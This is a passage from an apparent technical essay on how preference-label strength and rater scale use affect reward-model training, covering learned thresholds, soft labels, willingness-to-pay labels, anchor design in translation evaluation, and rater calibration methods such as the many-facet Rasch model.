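The link between raters and topics is clearest for language, since a rater of Korean answers has to read Korean. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the raters of non-English prompts gave fewer strong labels than the others. They may have reserved "much better" for larger differences in quality, or the responses may really have differed less. Either way, a margin loss would train the reward model to score non-English responses closer together, which would be correct only if the responses really differed less.

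A model could try to learn a separate scale for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues propose a small network that predicts this scale from the prompt. Their most successful version subtracts the margin from the reward gap, then divides the result by the scale. It won 65% of 800 comparisons against plain DPO, while the same method with a constant scale won 57%. However, dividing after the subtraction changes only how sharply the loss penalises a shortfall. The gap required for each label stays the same, so this version can't correct for a topic where raters use strong labels too freely. Another version lets the required gap vary, but it won only 53%, no better than fixed margins. Khorasani and colleagues also warn that the learned scale may reflect hard tasks or errors in their auxiliary models, as well as uncertainty in the labels.

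### Learning the thresholds from the data

The margins 3, 2 and 1 are guesses about the spacing of the labels. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the spacing by treating the labels as ordered categories in the threshold model. The labels run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to 3 (much better), with 0 for no preference. Six thresholds divide the possible reward gaps into seven intervals. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label, and training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together.

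They tried this loss in two forms. The symmetric form assumes that "slightly better" covers the same range of differences in either direction, so it learns only three thresholds, while the asymmetric form learns all six. A third method drops the probabilities and adds a penalty for each threshold that the gap falls on the wrong side of, so a prediction three levels off gets a larger penalty than one that is one level off.

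Learning rewards and thresholds together creates a difficulty, because the model can lower the loss just by enlarging both. Suppose a label's interval runs from 1 to 2 and the model gives the pair a gap of 1.5. The probability of the label is

σ(2 − 1.5) − σ(1 − 1.5) = 0.24

If all rewards and thresholds double, the interval runs from 2 to 4, the gap is 3, and the probability is 0.46. If they instead grow tenfold, the probability is 0.99. The model has learned nothing new about the responses, but the noise is now smaller relative to the gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that when every training label falls in its correct interval, this growth keeps lowering the loss, so no finite solution is best. In their experiments without regularization, the thresholds kept growing throughout training. They therefore add a regularization penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. Since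 the rewards have to fit between the thresholds, the penalty limits the rewards too.

They compared the three methods against the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, using three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets and two benchmarks. RM-Bench, like RewardBench, tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher. The table gives the best average percentage score from each family of methods.

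| Dataset and base model | RM-Bench, simpler losses | RM-Bench, learned thresholds | RewardBench, simpler losses | RewardBench, learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7 | 65.8 | 80.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 63.0 | 64.7 | 80.0 | 78.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.7 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 79.2 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.3 | 67.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 62.0 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
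| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 76.4 |

A simpler loss wins in four of the 12 comparisons, three of them with Mistral. On average, the best learned-threshold method leads the best simpler loss by half a point, but the best simpler loss changes between comparisons, and developers don't know in advance which it will be. Averaged over all 12 comparisons, the symmetric method scores 71.1, against 69.4 for the scaled loss, 69.1 for margins and 66.8 for soft labels. The other two learned-threshold methods average about 68, below both margins and scaling, so learning the thresholds is not an advantage by itself. The benefit seems to come from learning only a few thresholds, with a symmetry that matches how people compare things. Every result comes from a single random seed, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

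Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the symmetric method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for plain Bradley-Terry. When the symmetric model preferred the wrong response, the average reward gap was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for the plain model. They take this as a sign that the symmetric model is rarely confident when it is wrong. However, regularization keeps all its rewards small, whereas nothing fixes the size of the plain model's rewards. If the symmetric model's gaps are also several times smaller when it is right, much of the difference comes only from the scale of the rewards.

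### How well the model predicts strength

The paper's introduction gives an accuracy of about 85% within one level of the rater's label on held-out data. That figure comes from HelpSteer3 validation data, where the model predicted 55% of labels exactly. On the HelpSteer2 test set, it predicted 29.7% exactly and 72.5% within one level. The introduction therefore gives the more favourable of the two results, though the lower figures don't show that the higher ones are wrong, because the datasets differ.

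A simple baseline for the 72.5% is a program that always answers "no preference". In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs have no overall preference and 33% have a slight preference for one response or the other. If the test set has the same mix, this program would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time. The trained model clearly does better.

The rule also casts doubt on another comparison in the paper. Afsharrad and colleagues took reward models trained with the simpler losses, froze them and fitted thresholds afterwards. The best of these came within one level for only 48.7% of test pairs, and they conclude that rewards and thresholds must be trained together. But a constant answer does better than that, so the method probably failed for some more basic reason, such as overfitting to the training pairs, and is a weak baseline for judging joint training.

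### What the shift test covers

To test how poorly calibrated raters affect the symmetric method, Afsharrad and colleagues moved between 25% and 100% of the training labels by one level. Scores on RewardBench stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean labels. Replacing labels with random ones lowered the score much more, to 75.7 when half the labels were random and to 53.2, close to guessing, when all of them were. The researchers conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases in the labels.

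The test doesn't simulate systematic bias, though. Each affected label moves up or down with equal probability, independently of the others, so the shifts average out except at the ends of the scale. A rater who reads "much better" generously would consistently move labels away from zero.

A shift of one level also can't reverse a preference. It can turn "slightly better" into "no preference" or "better", but not into "slightly worse". RewardBench checks only which response gets the higher reward, so most of the relevant information remains even when every label has shifted. Afsharrad and colleagues did not run the test on the simpler losses, which might also have passed.

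If all raters shared the same generous reading, learned thresholds should absorb it, because one set of thresholds would fit everyone. When raters differ from each other, the difference can end up in the rewards instead. Ana's threshold for "much better" is 2 and Ben's is 3. Suppose Ana labels all the coding prompts, Ben labels all the poems, and the model learns a shared threshold of 2.5. It can still fit both raters' labels by stretching the rewards for code by a quarter and shrinking those for poems by a sixth. A difference in quality of 2.4 then becomes a reward gap of 3 for code and 2 for poems.

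A better test would give each simulated rater a fixed habit and a fixed set of topics, and compare reward gaps across topics. A model with separate thresholds for each rater might pass it if the raters share some items.

### What labels have to mean on average

Liu and colleagues ask what labels would have to mean for soft labels to be correct. They give each label a number Z between 0 and 1, for example 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better", 0.5 for "same", 0.25 for "slightly worse" and 0 for "worse". Their theory assumes that, for every pair of responses, the average of Z over the whole population of raters equals the share of that population that prefers the first response.

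Individual raters can be far off as long as their errors cancel. Liu and colleagues name this condition after the wisdom of the crowd and cite Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

When the condition holds, finer labels leave the correct answer unchanged but make each label less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A. With a forced choice, the labels are 1 for 80% of raters and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.16. If raters can report a tie, labeled 0.5, 60% might choose A and 40% the tie. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels make it harder for a model to fit chance patterns in the training sample.

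They say that their condition is no stricter than what the Bradley-Terry model already assumes. This is true for forced choices, where the average label is simply the share of raters who chose A. With worded labels, the condition also restricts how people use the words. Take a pair for which 75% of raters prefer A. If everyone says "better" about their own favourite, the average label is 0.75, as it should be. If everyone says "slightly better" instead, the average is

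0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

and the model learns a gap of 0.5 instead of 1.1. Nobody has been careless or dishonest here. The raters have reported mild preferences, and the formula has treated these as evidence that the population is more divided than it is.

For this reason, Liu and colleagues suggest defining the labels numerically in the instructions. For example, "slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population think the first response is better. If all raters judge this share correctly, they choose the same label, and the average of their labels is right.

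Under this instruction, raters predict what other people would prefer instead of judging quality themselves. Correcting a typo now makes a response plainly "better", while a poem that the rater loves but half of all readers would find dull becomes "same". The labels then fit the Bradley-Terry model well, but they no longer show how much anyone cares about the difference. Raters may also be poor at guessing what others prefer. The condition has to hold for every pair, so it fails if the raters on one topic all overestimate how widely people share their taste, even if such errors cancel out across the whole dataset.

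### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers need to know how much people care. Suppose two language models differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second gives the better answer to a request for a slogan. Someone who cares mainly about medical accuracy prefers the first model, and someone who cares mainly about slogans prefers the second. Yet their forced choices are identical, because they agree on which answer is better for each prompt. An algorithm given only those choices must recommend the same model to both people, so one of them gets the model they like less.

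The proof shows that no algorithm can always succeed with such data, though one might still succeed most of the time. If one model could give the best answer to every prompt, there would be no trade-off to settle. To see whether trade-offs arise in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began.

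The Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one response is than another from how often raters choose each, but most datasets have only one comparison per pair. Strength labels provide some of the missing information. Whitfill and Slocum don't think ordinary rating scales provide enough, because a 5 isn't necessarily worth five times as much as a 1.

Instead, they showed five labellers pairs of responses and asked for the most they would pay to get the better one, though nobody actually paid. This gave more than 25,000 judgements, and the labellers said that naming an amount took them only 6% to 10% longer than choosing a winner. After rescaling, the amount was 6.34 for a comparison between a list of common data structures and a response that consisted only of a spreadsheet error message. It was 0.13 for a comparison between two adequate explanations of "nuclear family".

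If w is the stated amount, the loss is

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

so a pair worth 50 times as much to the labeller has a target gap 50 times as large. In a small experiment, the researchers built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, which allowed labellers to say which whole model they preferred. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83%.

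With full-sized models, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% with amounts and 51.1% with choices. When the researchers weighted each case by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on choices did better where the responses differed mainly in style. These results are roughly what one would expect if amounts focus training on the cases people care about. However, the weighted measure gives the model trained on amounts an advantage, because it uses the same kind of data as that model's training.

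### Is money a common unit?

Dollar amounts have equal steps, unlike strength labels. Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how much money they have, but they don't discuss income differences between raters. If two people value a correction equally but a dollar matters half as much to the richer one, that person might offer $10 where the other offers $5. The loss would then give the richer person's opinion twice the weight. The amount a rater offers depends on their circumstances, much as a pain score depends on what the patient imagines at the top of the scale.

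The researchers divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. This removes the effect of income if a richer labeller offers twice as much for everything. They justify the division with their theorem that multiplying a reward by a constant changes nothing. But the theorem requires the constant to be the same for all prompts, and this procedure uses a different constant for each labeller. The division is therefore safe only if the labellers receive similar mixtures of prompts.

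Suppose Ana compares medical answers and would pay $10, $20 and $30 for three improvements, while Ben compares limericks and would pay $1, $2 and $3. Dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation ($10 for Ana, $1 for Ben) turns both sets into 1, 2 and 3. The model then treats the best limerick improvement as equal to the most important medical improvement, even though the researchers collected the amounts to weigh such improvements against each other. Without the division, Ana's larger amounts might reflect the importance of medicine, but they might also reflect her salary.

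Each training pair has a label from only one of the five people, so their amounts can't be compared item by item. On a small separate set that several of them labelled, they agreed about 67% of the time. For part of the dataset, labellers instead gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and judged the others relative to it. This resembles magnitude matching with tones and needs a similar assumption, that the reference improvement is worth the same to everyone on average. Randomly assigning prompts to labellers would avoid the worst of these problems. Each labeller's standard deviation would then reflect about the same mixture of medical questions and limericks, so dividing by it would remove much of the effect of income without erasing the difference between the topics.

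## Writing anchors that raters read alike

No loss function can fully undo differences in how raters read a scale, so developers have good reason to reduce those differences before rating begins. They can define each point on the scale more fully, show examples, train the raters, or have everyone rate some of the same items. Much of the evidence on these methods comes from machine translation, where researchers have scored text by hand for decades.

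### Defined levels

The Scalar Quality Metric is a scale from 0 to 6 for rating translations. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes every second level roughly as follows:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 6 | The meaning fully matches the source and its context, and the grammar is correct |
| 4 | Most of the meaning survives, perhaps with some grammar mistakes or small inconsistencies with the context |
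| 2 | Some of the meaning survives, but significant parts are missing and fundamental errors make the text hard to follow |
| 0 | Nearly all the information is lost, and grammar no longer matters |

Raters can also choose 1, 3 or 5, which have no descriptions. The definitions are much more detailed than a single word, but they still use vague words such as "most" and "some". They also combine meaning and grammar in one score, so a translation that keeps all of the meaning but has many grammar mistakes fits neither 6 nor 4.

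Freitag and colleagues gave these definitions to crowd workers and professional translators, who rated ten sets of English-to-German translations. Average scores ranged from 4.85 to 5.31 among crowd workers and from 3.32 to 5.16 among professionals. Both groups ranked the same human translation first and the same online system last. The professionals scored the top set only 0.15 points lower than the crowd workers did but the bottom set 1.53 points lower, so uniformly harsher scoring can't explain the difference.

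A separate group of professionals marked individual errors in the same translations and gave more penalty points to more serious errors. The best set averaged 0.75 points per segment and the worst averaged 2.99, which suggests that the crowd workers' scores were too close together. The crowd workers may have missed many of the errors. A definition helps raters decide how much an error matters, but only if they notice it.

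In 2022 the Conference on Machine Translation added seven labelled tick marks, based on this scale, to its 0-to-100 slider for most translation that was not into English. The best test of whether the labels made raters' scores more consistent would be to give a random half of the raters the plain slider, but the evidence from the campaigns is less direct. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) studied sets of translations that several raters had scored in the 2022 campaign. The labels may have reduced the differences between raters, but raters still used the range of scores very differently, even for translations of equal quality.

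Knowles and Lo also point out that even "perfect" can be ambiguous. Some languages require a translator to specify a person's gender even when the source sentence doesn't reveal it. If the translator guesses, one rater may give full marks because the guess could be right, while another may deduct points because it could be wrong. An anchor can prevent this disagreement only if its author has thought of such cases.

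The conference kept the labelled slider in 2023. In 2024 it switched to a method in which raters highlight errors and also give a score from 0 to 100, according to *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025). That paper kept the labelled slider for its own ratings, on the grounds that the newer method was unproven.

### Examples attached to the points

An example can show what a level means when a definition is vague. Behaviourally anchored scales, which come from personnel psychology, explain their points by describing things employees do. *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) credits Smith and Kendall with proposing such scales and applies the idea to engineers. Sprecher used factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together, to split a broad rating into separate components.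 Developers could do the same with "helpful" before choosing examples. If a scale mixes correctness with readability, an answer that is correct but unreadable is a poor example for any point on it.

Examples have to be unambiguous too. Developers can check this by removing the scores from their examples and asking other raters to score them. An example that nearly all of them score 2 is a good illustration of that level, but one that half score 2 and half score 4 would make the scale more confusing.

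Even a clear example can bias ratings towards its own value. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 crowd workers to rate chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. Of these workers, 41 chosen at random also saw the reply from the original conversation, with a stated value of 100 on both criteria. Some workers rated both criteria on one screen, and others on separate screens. The table gives average ratings and intraclass correlations.

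| Screen layout and example | Average rating | Consistency, readability | Consistency, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, no example | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Together, example worth 100 | 72.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Separate, no example | 61.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Separate, example worth 100 | 69.02 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Ratings moved towards 100 in both layouts. Consistency improved in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the fourth. Santhanam and colleagues suspect that raters agreed more because the example drew them all towards the same value, which would not make their judgements more accurate.

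A more favourable explanation is that an example worth 100 gives people a common unit, which they lack when they can use any numbers they like. Some change in the average would then be an intended effect of the method. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, or show whether the number or the text of the reply had the effect, because workers saw either both or neither. A follow-up could show some raters only the reply and others only the number.

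A flawed example can also mislead raters. *IndicMT Eval* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) found in pilot studies of translation into five Indian languages that raters who saw a reference translation tended to ignore some errors. The references were not always perfect. A rater who sees a flawed example at the top of a scale may reasonably conclude that its flaws don't count.

Developers could show examples at several levels, so that the examples don't pull all the ratings in one direction. The dialogue experiment didn't test this, because its only example was at 100.

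### Practice and discussion

Raters can also practise before they start rating. In frame-of-reference training, another method from personnel psychology, they score practice cases and receive feedback based on a common standard, to learn where one level ends and the next begins.

In *A Collection of Pragmatic-Similarity Judgments over Spoken Dialog Utterances*, Ward and Marco (2024) combined a scale labeled only at its ends with practice and discussion among the judges. Six to nine judges heard pairs of short recordings and rated how similar they were in feeling, tone and intent, from 1, "no similarities", to 5, "virtually identical". Judges first heard three examples, one for each extreme and one for the middle. They compared and discussed their ratings for the first ten pairs, and did so again from time to time.

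The average correlation between judges reached 0.72 for English and 0.66 for Spanish. All the judges practised in this way, and Ward and Marco had picked people they considered perceptive, so these figures don't show how much the practice helped. Correlations also don't measure whether some judges rated more harshly than others.

During the discussions, Ward and Marco told the judges that differences of opinion were welcome. Some judges had paid most attention to the speed of speech and others to how an utterance ended, and the researchers chose not to dictate which mattered more. Similarly, if the aim is to learn what people like, training for raters of model responses should teach what the points on the scale mean without telling raters which responses to prefer.

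Discussion can also fail to make raters agree. Sai and colleagues asked three crowd workers for each language to mark errors in the same translations and then discuss their disagreements. They also tried having a fourth person combine the three sets of marks. Neither approach made the markings consistent. Consistency improved only after the researchers hired language experts with translation experience.

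### A common set of sentences

Comparing scores is hardest when raters work in different languages, because no one can rate everything. Smith (2004) notes in *Methods for Assessing and Calibrating Response Scales Across Countries and Languages* that survey answers in different languages are comparable only if the questions and response scales are equivalent. A company that wants to know whether its Hindi translations are as good as its Portuguese ones needs the same equivalence.

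*Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) combines defined levels, examples and a calibration set. Its scale, XSTS, measures how closely two sentences match in meaning. The table gives a shortened definition and one of the paper's examples for each level.

| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than half of the core concepts match | A woman plays the violin; a young lady enjoys listening to the guitar |
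| 2 | Some details match, but an important difference changes the meaning | James voted for Biden; Biden voted for James |
| 3 | Mostly equivalent, with differences only in unimportant details | Sailors set out on a rainy Tuesday; sailors set out on a Tuesday |
| 4 | Near-equivalent, with differences only in expression, such as style or emphasis | An advert says to call for more information; another says to call now |
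| 5 | Equivalent in both meaning and expression | "What's up yu'all?"; "Howdy guys!" |

XSTS avoids the conflict between meaning and grammar by not penalising clumsy language. Licht and colleagues wanted to rate social media posts, which are often clumsy in the original, and considered fluency more subjective than meaning. They set a high bar for a 4 so that the scale could still tell very good translations apart.

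Licht and colleagues compared a four-point version of XSTS, with the top two levels merged, with a conventional five-point quality scale. They tested translation between English and six other languages, in both directions. Average agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.55 with XSTS and 0.43 with the conventional scale. However, XSTS had the higher kappa in only seven of the 12 comparisons. For Indonesian, its kappa was 0.12 into English and 0.99 out of English. The scales also differed in their number of points and in what raters were asked to judge, so the average gain can't be attributed to the definitions alone. Licht and colleagues say that a later study with the five-point version of XSTS confirmed the result.

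The same study shows why agreement isn't enough. When raters compared an English translation with an English reference, agreement was 0.54, compared with 0.43 for XSTS on translations into English. But the ratings often failed to separate human translations from machine translations, whereas XSTS separated them reasonably well.

For the calibration study, professional translators rated translations between English and 14 other languages. Each group also rated the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair contained a machine translation and a human reference translation, and in earlier rounds several raters had agreed on its score. The researchers took the median rating for each pair, averaged the medians for each language, and calculated

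shift = consensus score − the group's average score

They then added the shift to all of that group's scores. If the consensus is 3.0 and a group averages 3.2, each of the group's scores drops by 0.2 points. Here are four of the results for translation into English.

| Language | Group's score minus consensus | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian | +0.41 | 4.88 | 4.47 |
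| Hindi | +0.30 | 4.94 | 4.64 |
| Portuguese | −0.04 | 4.61 | 4.65 |
| Bulgarian | −0.49 | 3.70 | 4.19 |

The Slovenian and Bulgarian groups differed by 0.90 points on average when rating the same English sentences on a five-point scale. All the raters were professional translators who had completed training and received the same definitions and examples, so good anchors had not removed the difference.

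The adjustment moved Portuguese from fifth place to second and Hindi from first to third. This fitted the researchers' expectations, because Portuguese is closer to English and they had far more Portuguese training data. They had no true scores to check against, so they used spmBLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation. Its correlation with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.85 over both directions together, and also rose in each direction separately. Licht and colleagues call scores of this type "notoriously meaningless", so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

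They also tried adjusting the scores so that human translations averaged the same in every language, which raised the correlation slightly less, to 0.83. This adjustment assumes that the human translations are equally good in every language.

A calibration set resembles magnitude matching, with shared sentences in place of tones. It assumes that the groups have the same opinion of the English pairs on average, and that raters apply the same standard to these pairs as to translations from another language. Licht and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ. Shifting the scores corrects only for severity, not for stretched or compressed scales. Statistical adjustment can use the same shared items to estimate more than a shift.

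The method requires many extra ratings, because the 1,000 shared pairs came on top of 1,012 pairs in each direction. But a rater's average on a smaller shared set could still show how severely they rate before the main work starts, when there is time to explain the anchors again.

### Marking errors side by side

Some translation projects calculate the score from errors instead of asking raters to choose a number. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, raters highlight up to five errors per segment and classify each by type and severity. Most major errors count for five points and most minor ones for one. Raters still have to decide whether an error is "major". Freitag and colleagues dropped the "critical" level because they expected raters to disagree about the line between "major" and "critical".

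Raters don't always apply even these simpler labels consistently. Two systems often make the same mistake when translating the same sentence, and a rater who sees the translations separately may mark it in one and miss it in the other. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in translations shown singly and side by side. For errors that appeared in both translations, the table shows how often a translator highlighted the same words in each.

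| Translations compared | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, shown together | 26.78% | 67.50% |
| Chinese to English, not shown together | 26.77% | 46.90% |
| English to German, shown together | 45.07% | 78.70% |
| English to German, not shown together | 45.60% | 63.53% |

Consistency also improved between translations that had not appeared together. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons may have refined the translators' own standards for errors. The gains were about the same size when the severity of the error also had to match.

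Different translators still disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, rose only from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German. The side-by-side display helped each translator apply a standard consistently much more than it helped them all apply the same one. Consistent marks can also be wrong, since a translator can easily repeat a mistaken mark when both texts are on the screen.

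The same display might steady absolute ratings of model responses, but it could also create a contrast effect, in which an average response scores higher because it appears next to a bad one. Song and colleagues report that the side-by-side display did not change the overall evaluation of the systems, but they had deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which would have kept any contrast small.

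### Giving up on "very well"

Sometimes even the designers of a scale can't agree on its levels. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of answers to people's worries about vaccines. Each answer was supposed to build on an opinion the reader already held. In one example, the answer connects a worry about side effects with strong support for the military. The scale ran from 1, "very poorly tailored", to 5, "very well tailored". When members of the research team tried it, they found it hard to decide what separated "well tailored" from "very well tailored".

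They then tested the scale against comparisons, in which crowd workers chose the better-tailored answer or called the two equal. Workers agreed on 57.3% of labels with comparisons and 44.2% with scores. Scores also produced more ties, 19.5% of pairs against 8.5%. If the labels that aren't ties split evenly between the two answers, chance would give agreement of about 43% for comparisons and 36% for scores. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.26 for comparisons and 0.13 for scores, so comparisons did better, though agreement was low with both.

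The team chose comparisons for the rest of the human ratings. Agreement later rose again, to 73.2%, after the researchers invited back only the most accurate 8% of workers, raised their pay, offered bonuses and gave them regular feedback. The format stayed the same, so it cannot explain this second rise.

Before collecting any ratings, the team wrote five conditions for a successful answer. It should answer the worry fully, refer to the opinion, accept the opinion as true, connect it meaningfully to the worry, and be weaker without the opinion. Workers saw these conditions, but the labels on the scale didn't refer to them. If the score had been the number of conditions met, raters would have made five smaller decisions instead of deciding whether "very well" applied. The conditions may not be equally important, and "meaningfully" is still vague, but raters would at least have known that a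 4 required meeting four conditions.

### Rewriting a helpfulness scale

The following rewrite is an untested illustration. The original scale has the anchors "not helpful", "slightly helpful", "moderately helpful", "very helpful" and "extremely helpful". In the new version, the rater answers four questions in order and stops at the first "no".

1. Does the response address the request?
2. Is everything the user needs there and correct?
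3. Does the response follow every explicit instruction?
4. Is it free of any other fault that you can name?

A "no" to the first question gives a score of 1, a "no" to the second gives 2, and so on. A "yes" to all four gives a 5. Each level also has an example. Suppose a user's message gives a recipe for four people with 200 g of rice and two eggs, and asks for a single sentence saying how much of each to use for six.

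| Score | Old anchor | New anchor | Example response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not helpful | Does not address the request | "Rice is a staple food in many countries." |
| 2 | Slightly helpful | Something necessary is missing or wrong | "You need 300 g of rice." |
| 3 | Moderately helpful | Complete and correct, but breaks an explicit instruction | "You need 300 g of rice. You also need three eggs." |
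| 4 | Very helpful | Follows every instruction, but has another fault | "You need 300 g of rice and three eggs, so 300 g and three." |
| 5 | Extremely helpful | No fault that the rater can name | "You need 300 g of rice and three eggs." |

Ben might never call a one-line answer about rice "extremely helpful" under the old anchors, but with the new ones he has to give it a 5 unless he can name a fault. If he names one, the developer can read it and see whether he noticed something Ana missed or is still reserving the 5 for perfect answers.

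The rewrite moves some decisions from the raters to the developer. The new scale puts the two-sentence answer below the repetitive one because the shorter answer breaks an instruction, though many users would prefer it. A dangerously wrong answer gets a 2, which is higher than the 1 for a harmless irrelevant answer, so a developer who cares about harm would need to measure it on a separate scale. The questions also suit recipes better than poems. A dull poem with no nameable fault gets a 5, the same as a brilliant one, and asking raters to compare the two would separate them better.

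The developer could first have 20 raters sort the example responses without seeing the scores. If 18 put the repetitive answer at 4, the example is clear enough to keep. If 11 put the two-sentence answer at 3 and nine put it at 5, the developer should replace the example or explain the third question better. In a second test, the developer could randomly assign raters to the old or new anchors and, as in the pain-anchor trial, compare their scores with an outside measure. For requests like this one, that measure could be whether other people can write down the right quantities from the response alone.

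## Correcting for scale use after the ratings are in

Even with shared definitions, examples and training, the Slovenian and Bulgarian translation raters ended up nearly a point apart on a five-point scale. After collecting ratings like these, a developer can estimate how each rater used the scale and try to correct for the differences. Every correction method assumes that raters have something in common, such as the average quality of the responses they read or their opinion of a few fixed items. When that assumption is wrong, the correction can do more damage than the original differences.

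### Standardising each rater's scores

The simplest method uses only a rater's own scores:

adjusted score = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Subtracting each rater's average score removes differences in severity, and dividing by the rater's standard deviation removes differences in how widely raters spread their scores. If one rater gives three responses a 2, a 3 and a 4, and another gives the same responses a 1, a 3 and a 5, both end up with −1, 0 and 1. The method works even if no two raters scored the same response.

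It assumes that all raters received equally good responses, with the same spread of quality. Suppose Fay scores three answers from an old model, Gus scores three from a better new model, and both use the scale the same way.

| Rater | Answers from | Original scores | Adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | Old model | 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Gus | New model | 3, 4, 5 | −1, 0, 1 |

The original scores correctly put the new model two points ahead on average, but the adjusted scores make the models equal. Fay's best answer and Gus's worst were equally good, but after the adjustment Fay's has a 1 and Gus's has a −1. A reward model trained on the adjusted scores would learn nothing about what made the new model's answers better.

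Assigning responses to raters at random makes this less likely. If quality varies with a standard deviation of one point, the average quality of 20 randomly chosen responses typically differs from the overall average by 0.22 points, and that of 200 responses by 0.07. Corrections are therefore unreliable for raters who scored only a few responses. Standardising also removes real differences of opinion, because a rater who thinks less of every response can give the same low scores as one who uses the scale strictly.

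An increasing transformation of one rater's scores cannot change that rater's ranking or separate two responses that the rater scored equally. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) note this limit in calibrated sigma, another per-rater method. Changing the ranking or breaking ties requires more information, either from other raters or from something the rater wrote.

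### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model uses information from other raters. It estimates the quality of each response and the severity of each rater together, so it doesn't have to assume that everyone received equally good responses. In its basic form, the model is

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = q − s(j) − d(i) − t(k)

P(k) is the probability that rater j gives a response a score of k on criterion i, so the left-hand side is the log-odds of that score over the one just below it. On the right, q is the response's quality, s(j) is the rater's severity, d(i) is the criterion's difficulty, and t(k) is the threshold between the two scores. A criterion is difficult if raters seldom give high scores on it, which might be true of completeness but not of grammar.

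Suppose a response has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the four thresholds of a five-point scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1 − 0.5, or 0.5, so a 4 is 1.65 times as likely as a 3. For a rater with a severity of 0.8, the log-odds are 1 − 0.8 − 0.5, or −0.3, so a 4 is 0.74 times as likely as a 3. Across all five points, the first rater would give such responses an average of about 3.9, and the second about 3.2.

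In practice, software starts from the observed scores and estimates the qualities, severities, difficulties and thresholds that make those scores most probable. A 3 from a severe rater then counts as evidence of a better response than a 3 from a lenient one.

The formula also shows why raters must share items. If one group scores only the old model's responses and another only the new model's, we can add 1 to the quality of every new response and 1 to the severity of everyone who scored them without changing q − s(j), so the formula fits the data equally well with or without the change. If some raters score responses from both sets, the change no longer fits, because their severity would have to be 1 higher for new responses than for old ones, and the formula gives each rater only one severity.

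The model can also compare raters who have no items in common. If Ana and Ben rated some of the same items, and Ben and Carl rated some others, the model can compare Ana with Carl through Ben, but the errors accumulate. If each direct comparison of severity is typically off by 0.1, and the errors are independent, the comparison of Ana with Carl is typically off by about 0.14. Corrections are therefore poor when raters are linked by long chains with few shared items.

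### Why severity is not enough

The basic model uses one set of thresholds for all raters, so it can shift a rater's scale but can't stretch it. The rater with the stretched scale described earlier had thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3. These average 0, as Ana's do, so the model would estimate similar severity for both raters. But this rater gives a 4 to a very good response that Ana scores 5, and a 2 to a very bad one that she scores 1. Correcting this rater's scores would require raising the high ones and lowering the low ones, which a single severity value can't do.

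One solution is to replace t(k) with t(j,k), giving each rater separate thresholds. On a seven-point scale, this means estimating six thresholds per rater, which takes many more ratings than estimating severity alone. A rater who has never given a 1 provides very little information about where their lowest threshold lies.

The basic model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Mignemi and colleagues describe generalised versions that multiply the right-hand side of the formula by a number for each rater. A low number means that the rater's scores follow quality only loosely. A rater with a stretched scale, by contrast, may be perfectly consistent but need a larger difference in quality before changing the score. Mignemi and colleagues' own model also lets a rater's consistency change during a session, because of fatigue or learning, and lets a score depend on the quality of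 the previous item. Fitting these effects requires a record of the order in which each rater scored the items.

### A reanalysis of summarisation ratings

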